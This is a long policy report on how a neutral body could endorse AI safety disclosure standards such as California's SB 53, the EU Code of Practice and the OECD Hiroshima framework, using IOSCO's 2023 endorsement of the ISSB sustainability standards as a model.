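# Endorsing AI safety disclosure standards: how a neutral body could judge them against published criteria

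## What AI safety disclosure standards are, and what it means to endorse one

An AI safety disclosure standard sets out what the developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) must report about safety, and how, when and to whom. Lawmakers, regulators and international organisations have produced several since 2025, some as law and some as voluntary codes. Endorsing such a standard means that a body that did not write it checks it against stated criteria and publicly declares that it meets them. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's securities regulators, did this in 2023 for two sustainability reporting standards. An endorsement has no legal force of its own. It is meant to help the people who rely on the reports, such as investors, regulators, customers and members of the public, few of whom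 could examine the reporting rules for themselves.

### Why outsiders depend on what developers report

The company that trains a frontier model holds most of the evidence about its safety. Its staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, often using versions that nobody else can access. They know how they protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, and they watch how the model behaves when the company uses it internally, sometimes well before release. Outside researchers can test the released product, but that gives them only part of the evidence.

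*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act before the evidence is in, but that serious harm may come first if they wait. California responded by letting AI companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management, while requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it and giving public bodies the means to check.

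Disclosure was voluntary at first. Around the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, a group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out how a developer identifies, assesses and reduces severe risks from its own models. A company writes its framework about itself and can rewrite it, so the framework is not a disclosure standard. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these frameworks with international risk management standards and found that developers keep discretion over how much they disclose and in what detail. California's legislators made a similar complaint in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. They wrote that not every developer was reporting consistently or sufficiently, and that the government and the public needed mandatory, standardised reporting.

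### Three standards in use

Ziosi and colleagues explain that standards professionals reserve the word "standard" for a document that is produced by consensus, approved by a recognised body and reviewed every few years. SB 53 would not qualify under that definition. For disclosure, it is more useful to count any document that specifies what developers report.

SB 53, a California law, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers above a threshold of computing power and places heavier duties on those that also have large revenues. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it approaches ten matters, among them capability thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessment and the risks of using its models internally. The law sets these topics but leaves the content to the company. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish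 a transparency report, in which a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of third-party evaluators. Only the state receives regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents, which go to its disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services. State law exempts both from public records requests, so the public will see incidents only in an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information, first due in January 2027. A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

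The European Union instead has a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework and a Model Report for each model. The Model Report must contain far more than SB 53 requires. In it, the developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results independently. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model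 over the next six months. The developer has to publish only summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

Much of the chapter also prescribes how a company should manage risk, down to who on the board oversees it, so anyone judging it as a disclosure standard would have to separate the reporting duties from the rest. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

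The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the third scheme. It grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023 and produced an international code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* turns those actions into questions about an organisation's policies and practices. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The first version opened in February 2025 and had 39 questions in seven sections, by Brookings' count. The first round brought in 25 reports. The OECD (2026) has since moved to version 2.0, which it demonstrated on 2 June 2026, and invites organisations to update their reports every year.

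| Standard | What the company reports | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature: SB 53 (law) | Safety framework; transparency report; summaries of internal-use risk assessments; critical safety incidents | Framework: review at least yearly. Transparency report: at or before release. Summaries: every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Incidents: within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Public: framework and transparency report. Office of Emergency Services: summaries and incidents. Urgent incidents: an appropriate authority, such as the police |
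| Samwald and colleagues: EU Code, safety and security chapter (voluntary route to legal compliance) | Safety framework; Model Report; serious incidents | Framework: within five business days of internal approval. Model Report: by market release, with a possible delay of 15 business days. Incidents: first report within 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | AI Office, and national authorities for some incidents. Public: summaries where necessary |
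| OECD: Hiroshima framework (voluntary) | Answers to set questions on policies and practices | At any time, with a yearly update encouraged | Public, through the OECD's website |

These standards can require very different disclosures about the same incident. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights but are not yet known to have hurt anyone with them. Under the EU Code, this is a serious cybersecurity breach, and a signatory must make its first report to the AI Office within five days. Under SB 53, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer in California could lawfully not report it. A participant in the OECD scheme would describe its general policy on incidents, perhaps months later. Readers who find no report of a theft therefore can't conclude that none occurred, because the developer may not have been required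 to report it.

More formats are coming. Ziosi notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The case for an endorsing body rests less on the extra work of duplicate reporting than on whether any of these formats makes developers disclose what readers need to know. Developers can reduce the duplication by writing one document for several formats. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has shown how in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on other sources, including SB 53. The OECD also wants interoperability, and its launch statement (2026) describes a framework aligned with several risk management systems. These efforts make reporting easier, but a company that satisfies three weak formats with a single document has not helped its readers much.

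### Writing, endorsing, recognising, rating, auditing

People in this field use "endorse", "approve", "certify" and "assess" loosely, which hides differences in what somebody has judged and what follows from the judgement.

Writing a standard means deciding what companies must report. A legislature wrote SB 53, and a group of independent experts wrote the EU Code. The OECD took input from leading AI companies, academics and civil society, and piloted its framework with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The writers of a standard will naturally think it is good, so their opinion of it carries little weight as an endorsement.

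An endorsing body judges whether a company that faithfully followed the finished standard would give users what they need. It reviews the text, how the standard setter works, and how the setter will revise the text, but it does not assess any particular company. Its published judgment creates no new duties for anyone.

Recognition does change a company's legal duties. Under California's SB 53, for example, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document then counts as complying with the state's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, and failing to meet them violates state law. To make the designation, officials have to compare two standards, much as an endorsing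 body would. People probably confuse recognition with endorsement because recognition often includes a judgement of quality. But someone with no power to change a company's duties could make and publish the same judgement.

Raters and auditors both assess companies, but a rater scores what a company has published, while an auditor examines test logs and internal decisions and interviews staff to find out whether the published account is reliable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (the usual summary of a model's properties and test results), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Outsiders could spot that lapse because a whole document was missing. Had xAI published a card with inaccurate results, a rater working from published documents might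 well have given it credit.

### A rating put to the test

The study by Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI is a good test of these distinctions because at first sight it resembles an endorsement exercise, with published criteria, a documented method and a public result. It scores the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul promise against 65 weighted criteria. These are derived from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI. Four dimensions count equally towards the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

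The authors scored each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion as 0% (the framework does not mention the matter), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% (exemplary), and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

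The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic led with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from not doing things that at least one developer already does. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best available practice would earn 75%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the company is willing to accept. The authors conclude that the frameworks may be better understood as tools for the companies' own use than as a means of holding them to account.

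Stelling and colleagues say their criteria describe an aspiration, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company does 18% of what it should. A framework earns credit for containing a process, regardless of the process's quality. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Other raters also rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues scored them almost equally, largely because AI Lab Watch counts more than the text of the frameworks. These limits do not make the study unsound, and its published reasoning lets readers dispute any single score, but the ranking depends a good deal on what the rater chose to look at.

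Even if every number in the study is accurate, it doesn't show whether any disclosure standard should be endorsed, because it scores companies rather than standards. On risk tolerance, for example, the study checked whether each company's framework states one, while an endorsing body would check whether each standard requires developers to state one. The EU Code roughly does, since a signatory must describe and justify the criteria by which it decides that a risk is acceptable (though it owes the full version to the AI Office, not to the public). SB 53 seems not to, since it requires a description of how the company approaches capability thresholds but does not mention a tolerance for risk.

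The two judgements can differ in either direction. A conscientious developer could score well where no standard applies. Because SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer, a developer could probably comply by publishing a framework that Stelling and colleagues would rate near the bottom. Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks may even encourage vague ones, since a promise to "consider" something is hard to break.

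An endorsing body can use ratings as evidence, but they don't replace its own judgement. If frameworks written to satisfy a standard kept scoring badly on matters that users care about, that would count against the standard. The 2025 scores can't yet be used this way to judge SB 53, because the companies wrote most of these frameworks as voluntary pledges before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some provisions of the EU Code, but leave a systematic mapping to future work. Such a mapping would come closer to assessing a standard than anything in their study.

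### Whether anyone has endorsed one

No outside body is known to have endorsed an AI safety disclosure standard on IOSCO's pattern, by testing it against published criteria and declaring it fit for purpose without giving it legal effect. This statement is not based on a systematic survey of standards bodies, investor groups and professional associations, so such an endorsement may exist.

The OECD's list of participants in its scheme, published on its website, could be mistaken for an endorsement of the framework. Under the rules of the scheme's first version, the OECD also displayed participants' names and logos. Its staff then checked that an organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but did not assess the substance of the answers. CADE reported that the OECD stressed that a listing was neither an endorsement nor a certification. Because a listing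 concerns the participants, it would not have been a judgement on the framework even if the OECD had vouched for every answer.

The EU comes closer, because EU bodies have judged a standard. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act, and the Commission calls this "the endorsement". But the confirmation is recognition rather than endorsement, because it lets signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply with the law. The Commission is also hardly an outsider, since its AI Office receives the Model Reports and chairs the taskforce of companies that have signed the Code.

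## How securities regulators endorsed the ISSB standards

On 25 July 2023, IOSCO endorsed two standards on how companies should report to investors about sustainability. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) had issued them a month earlier. IFRS S1 sets general requirements for reporting sustainability-related risks and opportunities, and IFRS S2 covers climate. The ISSB is part of the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit whose older board writes the accounting standards that more than 140 jurisdictions require.

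IOSCO's endorsement of the ISSB standards is the fullest model for anyone who wants to endorse an AI safety disclosure standard, because IOSCO published its criteria, an outline of its method and its reasons. When it announced the decision, IOSCO (2023) recalled that it had endorsed the Foundation's accounting standards in 2000 and that countries around the world then adopted them. IOSCO's members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, so companies and governments have reason to care what it thinks even when it can't compel them.

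### From task force to decision

IOSCO's Board set up a Sustainable Finance Task Force in February 2020 and asked it, among other things, to find gaps in companies' sustainability reports. A year later, IOSCO said common standards were urgently needed and proposed that a new board under the IFRS Foundation write them. IOSCO had argued for creating the new board before judging its work, which could have affected IOSCO's neutrality.

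In March 2021, IOSCO announced a technical expert group led jointly by the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (IOSCO, 2021). The ISSB did not exist yet, so the group started with a prototype climate standard from five organisations that ran voluntary reporting schemes. Its task was to assess whether a standard built on the prototype could meet the core information needs of capital markets, fit with existing accounting standards, and provide a basis for audits.

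IOSCO published the criteria in June 2021 in its *Report on Sustainability-related Issuer Disclosures* (2021). In the accompanying release, IOSCO (2021) made its endorsement of the new board's standards conditional on strong governance and on content that would help investors make decisions.

The ISSB was established in November 2021 and published drafts of both standards in March 2022. IOSCO's Board discussed the drafts that July and identified three practical issues, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Welcomes The Strong Stakeholder Engagement On Proposals For A Comprehensive Global* (2022). The first was how to scale and phase in the requirements for companies with less experience of sustainability reporting. The second was the need for clearer definitions and more guidance and examples. The third was how and when to bring in industry-specific data, which investors value highly but some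 companies would at first struggle to supply.

At the same meeting, the Board agreed to use the 2021 attributes as its criteria for endorsement. They predated both the drafts and the ISSB itself, so IOSCO can hardly have tailored them to the text. But they became the official test only after IOSCO had seen the drafts, and the wording of two of them changed between the 2021 and 2023 publications. Under the 2021 list, a standard had to "establish" its narrative content, metrics, location, format and audit expectations. By 2023, it also had to take a principles-based approach overall. The attribute on auditing first required a framework that could be "integrated" with financial reporting standards, and later one that could be "compatible" with them, which is slightly easier to satisfy. The changes are small, but the endorsement decision does not mention them and refers to the criteria published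 in June 2021. Another endorsing body could avoid suspicion of tailoring by listing any changes to its criteria.

The formal review ran from February to June 2023. The ISSB issued the final standards on 26 June, and IOSCO announced its decision 29 days later.

### Where the criteria came from

The task force based its criteria on two pieces of research it did in the second half of 2020. It consulted about 60 asset managers in 19 jurisdictions, as a proxy for investors in general, to learn what information investors wanted. It also read the reports of 90 companies from five sectors and six jurisdictions to see what companies were disclosing.

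The asset managers most often asked for a mandatory common international standard. They wanted companies to combine narrative with figures and to show how sustainability affected their strategy and finances. The reports fell well short of this. Only about 40% of the companies used any sustainability framework or standard. Of those, 80% cited the Global Reporting Initiative, which serves a wide range of stakeholders as well as investors. Many of these companies followed it selectively and did not always say which parts they had left out. Figures were scarce, and companies often measured the same thing in different units.

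IOSCO organised these findings under five headings, each of which paired something investors wanted with a shortfall in what companies supplied. These headings became the dimensions of the criteria. This makes the criteria easier to defend, because anyone who asks why a standard should contain industry-specific metrics, for example, can read why asset managers wanted them.

The task force also compared six voluntary frameworks, dating from 1997 to 2017, with its list of attributes. No framework had every attribute. None prescribed a format or audit requirements, and none had a structured way to handle topics that become important to investors over time. IOSCO saw these gaps as a strong reason for a single global standard that would build on all six. The comparison also tested the criteria before anyone used them to judge the ISSB's work, and showed that they could be used to distinguish between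 frameworks.

### The five dimensions

The final criteria contain 20 attributes under five dimensions. Several attributes refer to "enterprise value", which is roughly what a company is worth to those who finance it.

| Dimension | Attributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Completeness, consistency and comparability | 2 | Gives investors what they need to assess how sustainability issues affect enterprise value; promotes internationally comparable disclosures |
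| 2. Principles, frameworks and standards | 3 | Builds on existing frameworks; takes a principles-based approach while prescribing some content, metrics and formats |
| 3. Topic scope and materiality | 5 | Covers physical climate risks and the risks of moving to a low-carbon economy; keeps up with changing science and investor preferences; gives industry-specific guidance |
| 4. Narrative disclosures and quantitative metrics | 6 | Gives guidance on science-based metrics; covers short, medium and long-term targets and the assumptions behind them; specifies where and in what format companies report |
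| 5. Links to business strategy and finances | 4 | Fits with financial reporting standards; gives guidance on the financial impact of sustainability issues; makes independent audit and assurance easier |

The attributes require different kinds of assessment. A reviewer can read the text to check whether a standard specifies the location of disclosures, but whether it gives investors the information they "need" is a judgement about people and markets, and two careful reviewers could disagree about it. IOSCO did not weight the attributes or set a pass mark.

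### How the review worked

The task force's reviewers read the near-final standards paragraph by paragraph, along with the ISSB's worked examples and explanations of its choices. They checked the near-final text against the criteria, then compared it with the final version. In Markets Media's *IOSCO welcomes final phase of ISSB sustainability reporting standards*, the task force's chair describes the work as an independent assessment of both "quality and governance".

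IOSCO had said in July 2022 that the endorsement process would begin after the ISSB issued its final standards, but the reviewers could start early because the ISSB gave them successive drafts in confidence from February 2023. Early access let IOSCO publish a detailed decision within a month. Because the drafts were confidential, outsiders could not follow the review as it happened and have to rely on the published assessment, which gives reasons under each attribute but does not reproduce the paragraph-by-paragraph analysis.

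To check governance, IOSCO turned to the Monitoring Board, the group of public authorities that oversees the IFRS Foundation, for assurance that the ISSB had followed appropriate due process. The Monitoring Board confirmed its support. This is rather weak evidence, because IOSCO chairs the Monitoring Board and the assessment does not describe any separate examination of matters such as how the ISSB had dealt with objections to its drafts.

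The most useful part of IOSCO's method is that it separates the quality of a standard from the process of adopting it. IOSCO mainly assessed the standards "in steady state", meaning as they would work once companies were used to them. The assessment covered everything written into the standards, including permanent allowances for less able companies and temporary reliefs for newcomers. It left out choices that were up to each jurisdiction, such as which companies to cover and whether to give them extra time. The ISSB was preparing separate guidance on those choices but had published only an overview when IOSCO endorsed the standards.

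Without this distinction, an endorsing body could reject a good standard because some countries weren't ready for it, or approve a weak one because it was easy to adopt. The drawback is that users read reports from particular companies in a particular year, under whatever exemptions the local regulator has allowed, so they never see a standard in steady state. IOSCO partly addressed this by commenting on the balance between the reliefs in the standards and those that jurisdictions might add.

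### The verdict

IOSCO concluded that both standards "fully meet" the attributes under all five dimensions. It called them an "effective and proportionate global framework of investor-focused disclosures", with IFRS S2 covering climate and IFRS S1 covering sustainability more generally. It also found them a suitable basis for developing an assurance framework.

It attached observations to its findings on three of the dimensions:

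- On principles and frameworks, it wanted more guidance on how companies should use the flexibility that the standards allow them, and continued work to support adoption.
- On scope and materiality, it wanted more help for companies in identifying what is material, and noted that the ISSB would need to develop its standards further.
- On links to business and finance, it raised the visibility of financial effects and the difficulty of giving assurance on forward-looking information.

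IOSCO attached no such observations to the other two dimensions, although it conceded under comparability that the reliefs might make companies' reports harder to compare. It accepted this risk because it judged that the ISSB had struck an appropriate balance, that similar reliefs in financial reporting had not stopped practices from converging, and that investor demand would push companies towards better reports. The last reason is a forecast about markets, which IOSCO could not confirm by reading the standards.

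"Fully meet" was also a generous judgement. One attribute requires a standard to specify the location of disclosures and provide a common taxonomy, a shared set of labels for reported data. IFRS S1 does not prescribe a location, and the IFRS Foundation was still working towards a taxonomy. IOSCO agreed with the ISSB's approach to location because it reduces duplicate reporting and suits countries that already have their own rules on where companies report. Yet one of the improvements IOSCO had suggested to the prototype in 2021 was to specify the location of information.

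Under another attribute, the standard should include guidance on measuring gaps against objective, science-based criteria. IFRS S2 does not require companies to set science-based climate targets. IOSCO still judged that it met the attribute, because companies must disclose how the latest international climate agreement has informed their targets and whether they derived them using a recognised method for their sector. Investors can therefore see whether a target has a scientific basis.

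Both decisions are defensible. A reviewer who required standards to meet every attribute to the letter would fail good ones over details, and it makes sense to ask whether a standard achieves an attribute's purpose in another way. But "fully" is the wrong word for that. "Achieves the purpose by other means" would have been more accurate, and IOSCO would have lost little by using it. The assessment defines no lower grade, so readers can't tell how large a gap would have changed the result. The compromises appear only in the notes under each attribute, which most people who hear that IOSCO endorsed the standards will never read.

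### What the endorsement did not do

The endorsement had no legal force. IOSCO asked its members only to "consider ways" of adopting, applying or drawing on the standards, so a regulator that considered them and changed nothing could claim to have complied. IOSCO did encourage jurisdictions to consider making the standards compulsory, or to let companies use them voluntarily where no other framework existed, but it left the choice to them. The IFRS Foundation (2023) fairly described the endorsement as a "strong signal" to jurisdictions that the standards were fit for purpose. The value of such an endorsement depends partly on how many jurisdictions acted on it.

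IOSCO also said that it was not endorsing any other standard that the ISSB's standards refer to. One of these is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a 2004 accounting standard that IFRS S2 generally requires companies to use when measuring their emissions. Another is a set of industry-based standards from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which predate the ISSB's own and which both ISSB standards direct companies to consider. IOSCO counted the use of the Protocol in favour of IFRS S2 when it judged the climate metrics, so it relied on a document that it declined to endorse. It was more careful with the SASB standards, saying that if the ISSB ever wanted to make their metrics binding, the detailed content would first need broad consultation and the Foundation's full due process.

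The endorsement also did not make any company's report reliable. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO welcomes international ethics standards for sustainability assurances* quotes the task force's chair as saying that "only through independent assurance will we have credible statements". The matching assurance standards were still in development when IOSCO endorsed the disclosure standards.

### Asking the same questions of an AI safety standard

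IOSCO wrote its criteria for investors and sustainability, so they need changes before anyone can apply them to AI. This table shows this report's own adaptation, which keeps the five dimensions so that readers can see what has changed.

| IOSCO's dimension | Question for an AI safety disclosure standard | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Completeness, consistency and comparability | Could users judge from the reports how serious a model's risks are and how well its developer controls them, and could they compare developers? | Both attributes, with severe harm in place of enterprise value |
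| 2. Principles, frameworks and standards | Does the standard fix enough content to make reports comparable, while leaving room for better test methods? | The balance of principle and prescription; building on earlier frameworks counts for less |
| 3. Topic scope and materiality | Which risks, models and uses must developers report on, and how quickly can the standard setter add new ones? | Most attributes, but not industry-specific guidance |
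| 4. Narrative disclosures and quantitative metrics | Must developers explain their tests well enough for others to interpret the results, and say in advance which results would make them act? | Most attributes, but without settled science-based metrics |
| 5. Links to business strategy and finances | Do the reports show how safety findings changed the developer's decisions, and could an independent practitioner check them? | Assurance; the links to financial statements drop out |

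Of the securities regulators' criteria, comparability is the easiest to apply to AI safety disclosures, but it is hard to meet. Because SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework to the developer, two companies could comply fully and still describe their capability thresholds in ways that can't be compared. The EU Code's random samples of test inputs and outputs make comparison easier, because readers can see what a company's score represents.

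Building on existing frameworks is a weaker reason to endorse a standard in AI than it was in sustainability reporting. IOSCO had more than 20 years of voluntary sustainability reporting to draw on, and asset managers could say what they found useful in it. Few AI developers published safety frameworks before about 2024, and the SaferAI ratings suggest that most of these frameworks are poor. A new standard close to current practice would be easy for companies to follow but might repeat the gaps in that practice. An endorsing body should ask what the standard setter learned from earlier frameworks, and give no credit for resemblance alone.

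Among IOSCO's attributes on scope, keeping up with new knowledge matters more for AI than for climate, since a new model can have a capability that no earlier one had. The endorsing body would need to check how often the standard setter revises the text and whether it can act between scheduled reviews. Industry-specific guidance has little use when all the reporting companies are in one industry. Guidance for different kinds of release might replace it, because a developer that publishes its model's weights can't withdraw them later, while one that runs the model on its own servers can still restrict access.

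The fourth dimension is the hardest to transfer to AI. Companies report emissions in a common unit using an established method of measurement, but AI developers have no agreed unit for how much a model would help someone build a weapon, and a low test score may mean only that the testers didn't try very hard. IOSCO's treatment of science-based targets suggests a way around this. A disclosure standard could require each developer to state its own threshold for dangerous capability, explain where it came from and say whether it matches any outside benchmark, rather than set a threshold itself.

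This can easily become too lenient, however. IOSCO passed IFRS S2 because the standard requires companies to disclose specific facts about their targets. Under SB 53, a developer might need to write only a few general sentences about capability thresholds. An endorsing body that passed SB 53 on this point would therefore be reaching IOSCO's conclusion without the evidence that supported it.

The attributes about fitting with financial reporting standards have no direct equivalent in AI safety, because developers don't produce an established set of audited safety accounts that a new report could connect to. Investors in a developer may still want to know what a safety failure would cost it, but most other users need to know whether the findings changed what the company did, for example whether a bad test result led it to delay a release or strengthen its safeguards. The EU Code comes close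 to requiring this, since a developer must justify accepting a model's risks.

IFRS S1 and S2 borrowed heavily from accounting, including the definition of materiality and terms such as cash flow, which companies and auditors already understood. IOSCO could take that vocabulary largely as given, but AI safety standards without the financial link could not rely on it. A body endorsing them would have to examine definitions much more closely, because a reporting duty can depend on what the standard counts as a "critical safety incident" or a "substantially modified" model.

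IOSCO's list of attributes does not cover urgent events or harm caused by publication, both of which are important for AI. In 2021 IOSCO suggested that the ISSB consider guidance on interim reports of material changes, but this never became a criterion. A body endorsing AI standards should ask which incidents a developer must report and how soon. It should also ask whether publication could do harm, since a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards may help attackers as well as researchers.

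The third gap concerns who receives the information. The ISSB's standards are for reports to investors, so IOSCO never had to ask whether a disclosure would be public. Under SB 53 and the EU Code, some of the most useful information goes only to public authorities. An endorsing body can judge from the text whether these disclosure requirements serve the authorities well, but it would have to judge separately whether the published part is enough for everyone else. It could reasonably endorse a standard for regulators but not for the public.

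## User focus: whose questions the standard must answer

A disclosure standard has user focus if its writers decided whose decisions the reports should inform, and then chose the contents for those people. IOSCO could assume the users were investors, since protecting investors is a securities regulator's job. The choice is harder for frontier AI, because most of the people a model could hurt own no shares in the company that trained it.

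Materiality turns the choice of user into a rule that a company can apply. Information is material if it could change a user's decision, so nobody can apply the test without first naming the user. Suppose a developer finds that its new model is somewhat better than the last one at helping a novice grow a dangerous virus. An investor who expects no effect on sales might reasonably ignore this finding, but a public health official could not.

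### The investor test and the wider test

The ISSB's standards use a two-step investor test. A company first identifies the risks and opportunities that it could reasonably expect to change its cash flows, its access to finance or its cost of capital, whether soon or many years ahead. For an AI developer, a faulty model might lead to refunds (cash flows), and a run of accidents might lead lenders to refuse loans (access to finance) or charge more interest (cost of capital). The company then reports any information about these risks and opportunities that could reasonably change the decisions of investors, lenders and other creditors if it were omitted, misstated or obscured.

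American courts take much the same approach in securities law. As Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues explain in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. For an event that may never happen, the courts consider both its probability and its magnitude, so even an improbable disaster can be material.

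The wider test also counts harm to outsiders. Partnership on AI calls this impact materiality in *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft the non-profit published in July for companies to try out. It covers effects on people, society and the environment, whether or not they appear in the company's accounts. The main users of this information are civil society organisations, governments and academics.

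The draft is for any company that develops, deploys or uses AI. Its four parts (governance, strategy, the management of impacts and risks, and metrics and targets) follow the pattern of existing sustainability standards. Some of its questions, such as which thresholds trigger the board's attention or public disclosure and how contracts divide liability along the chain from developer to customer, would suit a frontier developer well.

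But Partnership on AI did not set out to write a new standard. It lets each company use the definition of materiality from its jurisdiction or chosen reporting standard, and advises companies to disregard any requirement that would produce immaterial information. Two developers with identical models could therefore both follow the recommendations, but only the one using the broader definition would have to report a danger to outsiders that didn't threaten its own finances.

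### The case for writing for investors

Those who would make investors the main users reason that investors have money at stake, a legal right to the truth, and power over the company.

Investors have a lot of money at stake in frontier AI. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, which would have raised about $64 billion at the top price. Many savers already had a stake through Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI. People with that much to lose have good reason to read a safety report closely, and they can pay analysts to read it for them. But as investors, they care about safety only where it affects the value of their shares.

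The legal premise is also strong, at least for listed companies. Strauss and colleagues want the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to build on it. They propose official guidance on which AI risks are material, a standing section on AI in the annual report, and a new item for AI incidents on Form 8-K, the notice listed companies file within four business days of a significant event. They also want the SEC to prosecute misleading claims about AI, and Congress to undo a 2012 law that made it easier for very large firms to stay private. Their model is the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents, which they think made companies' reports faster and easier to compare.

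To show that existing law does not produce enough disclosure, researchers collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from 1,741 companies, dated November 2022 to September 2025. Nearly all concerned business matters such as licensing deals, partnerships and financial results. The count can't show how many material incidents companies did not disclose, or whether there were many to report. But the filings suggest that a general right to material information yields little about AI risk unless someone specifies what to report.

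Strauss and colleagues would spell out a fairly narrow set of material incidents. Their examples are systematic model failures, major outages, errors that force a company to compensate many customers, and the loss of access to another firm's model. They deliberately tie reporting to effects on operations, customers or financial results rather than to what they call abstract capability. That is sensible for a bank that uses a chatbot, but it could leave out a frontier developer's most important finding of the year, such as a dangerous ability that testers discovered in an unreleased model.

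The premise about power is the weakest. Investors can influence companies by selling shares, voting or refusing new capital. A Korea Times opinion piece, *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), argues that shareholders could become a constituency for safety. Some evidence from climate reporting also suggests that disclosure in investors' documents changes how companies affect everyone else. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them in their annual reports.

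Anthropic's new shareholders have little of this power. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company issues. A separate trust appoints four of the seven directors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned investors its structure may make it hard to replace directors and managers.

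Where investors do have power, they may use it to demand speed. Legal experts quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) worry that the demands of a public listing could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended waiting 60 to 90. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* presents the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. That is only one reading, and Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which investors are very unlikely to have asked for.

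### A trillion-dollar company and a ten-trillion-dollar accident

Even investors with full information and full control would want less safety than everyone else does. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that one of its models causes an accident costing the world $10 trillion.

- Society's expected loss is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year.
- The company's expected loss is at most 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

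At least nine-tenths of the expected damage falls on people other than the developer's owners. If the developer could halve the chance of the accident by spending $2 billion a year on precautions, society would save $5 billion a year in expected losses, but the owners would save at most $500 million. The precautions would be well worth the money for society, but the owners would lose money on them. The probability and the damage are invented, but the size of the company is realistic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at about $1.3 trillion.

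The investor test might not keep this accident out of the developer's report, since most shareholders would want to know about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything. But they have no financial reason to ask how much worse than bankruptcy it could get, because they would lose the same amount in an accident costing $1 trillion as in one costing $10 trillion. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi notes in passing that the company might kill everyone, but that the two investments would then perform identically.

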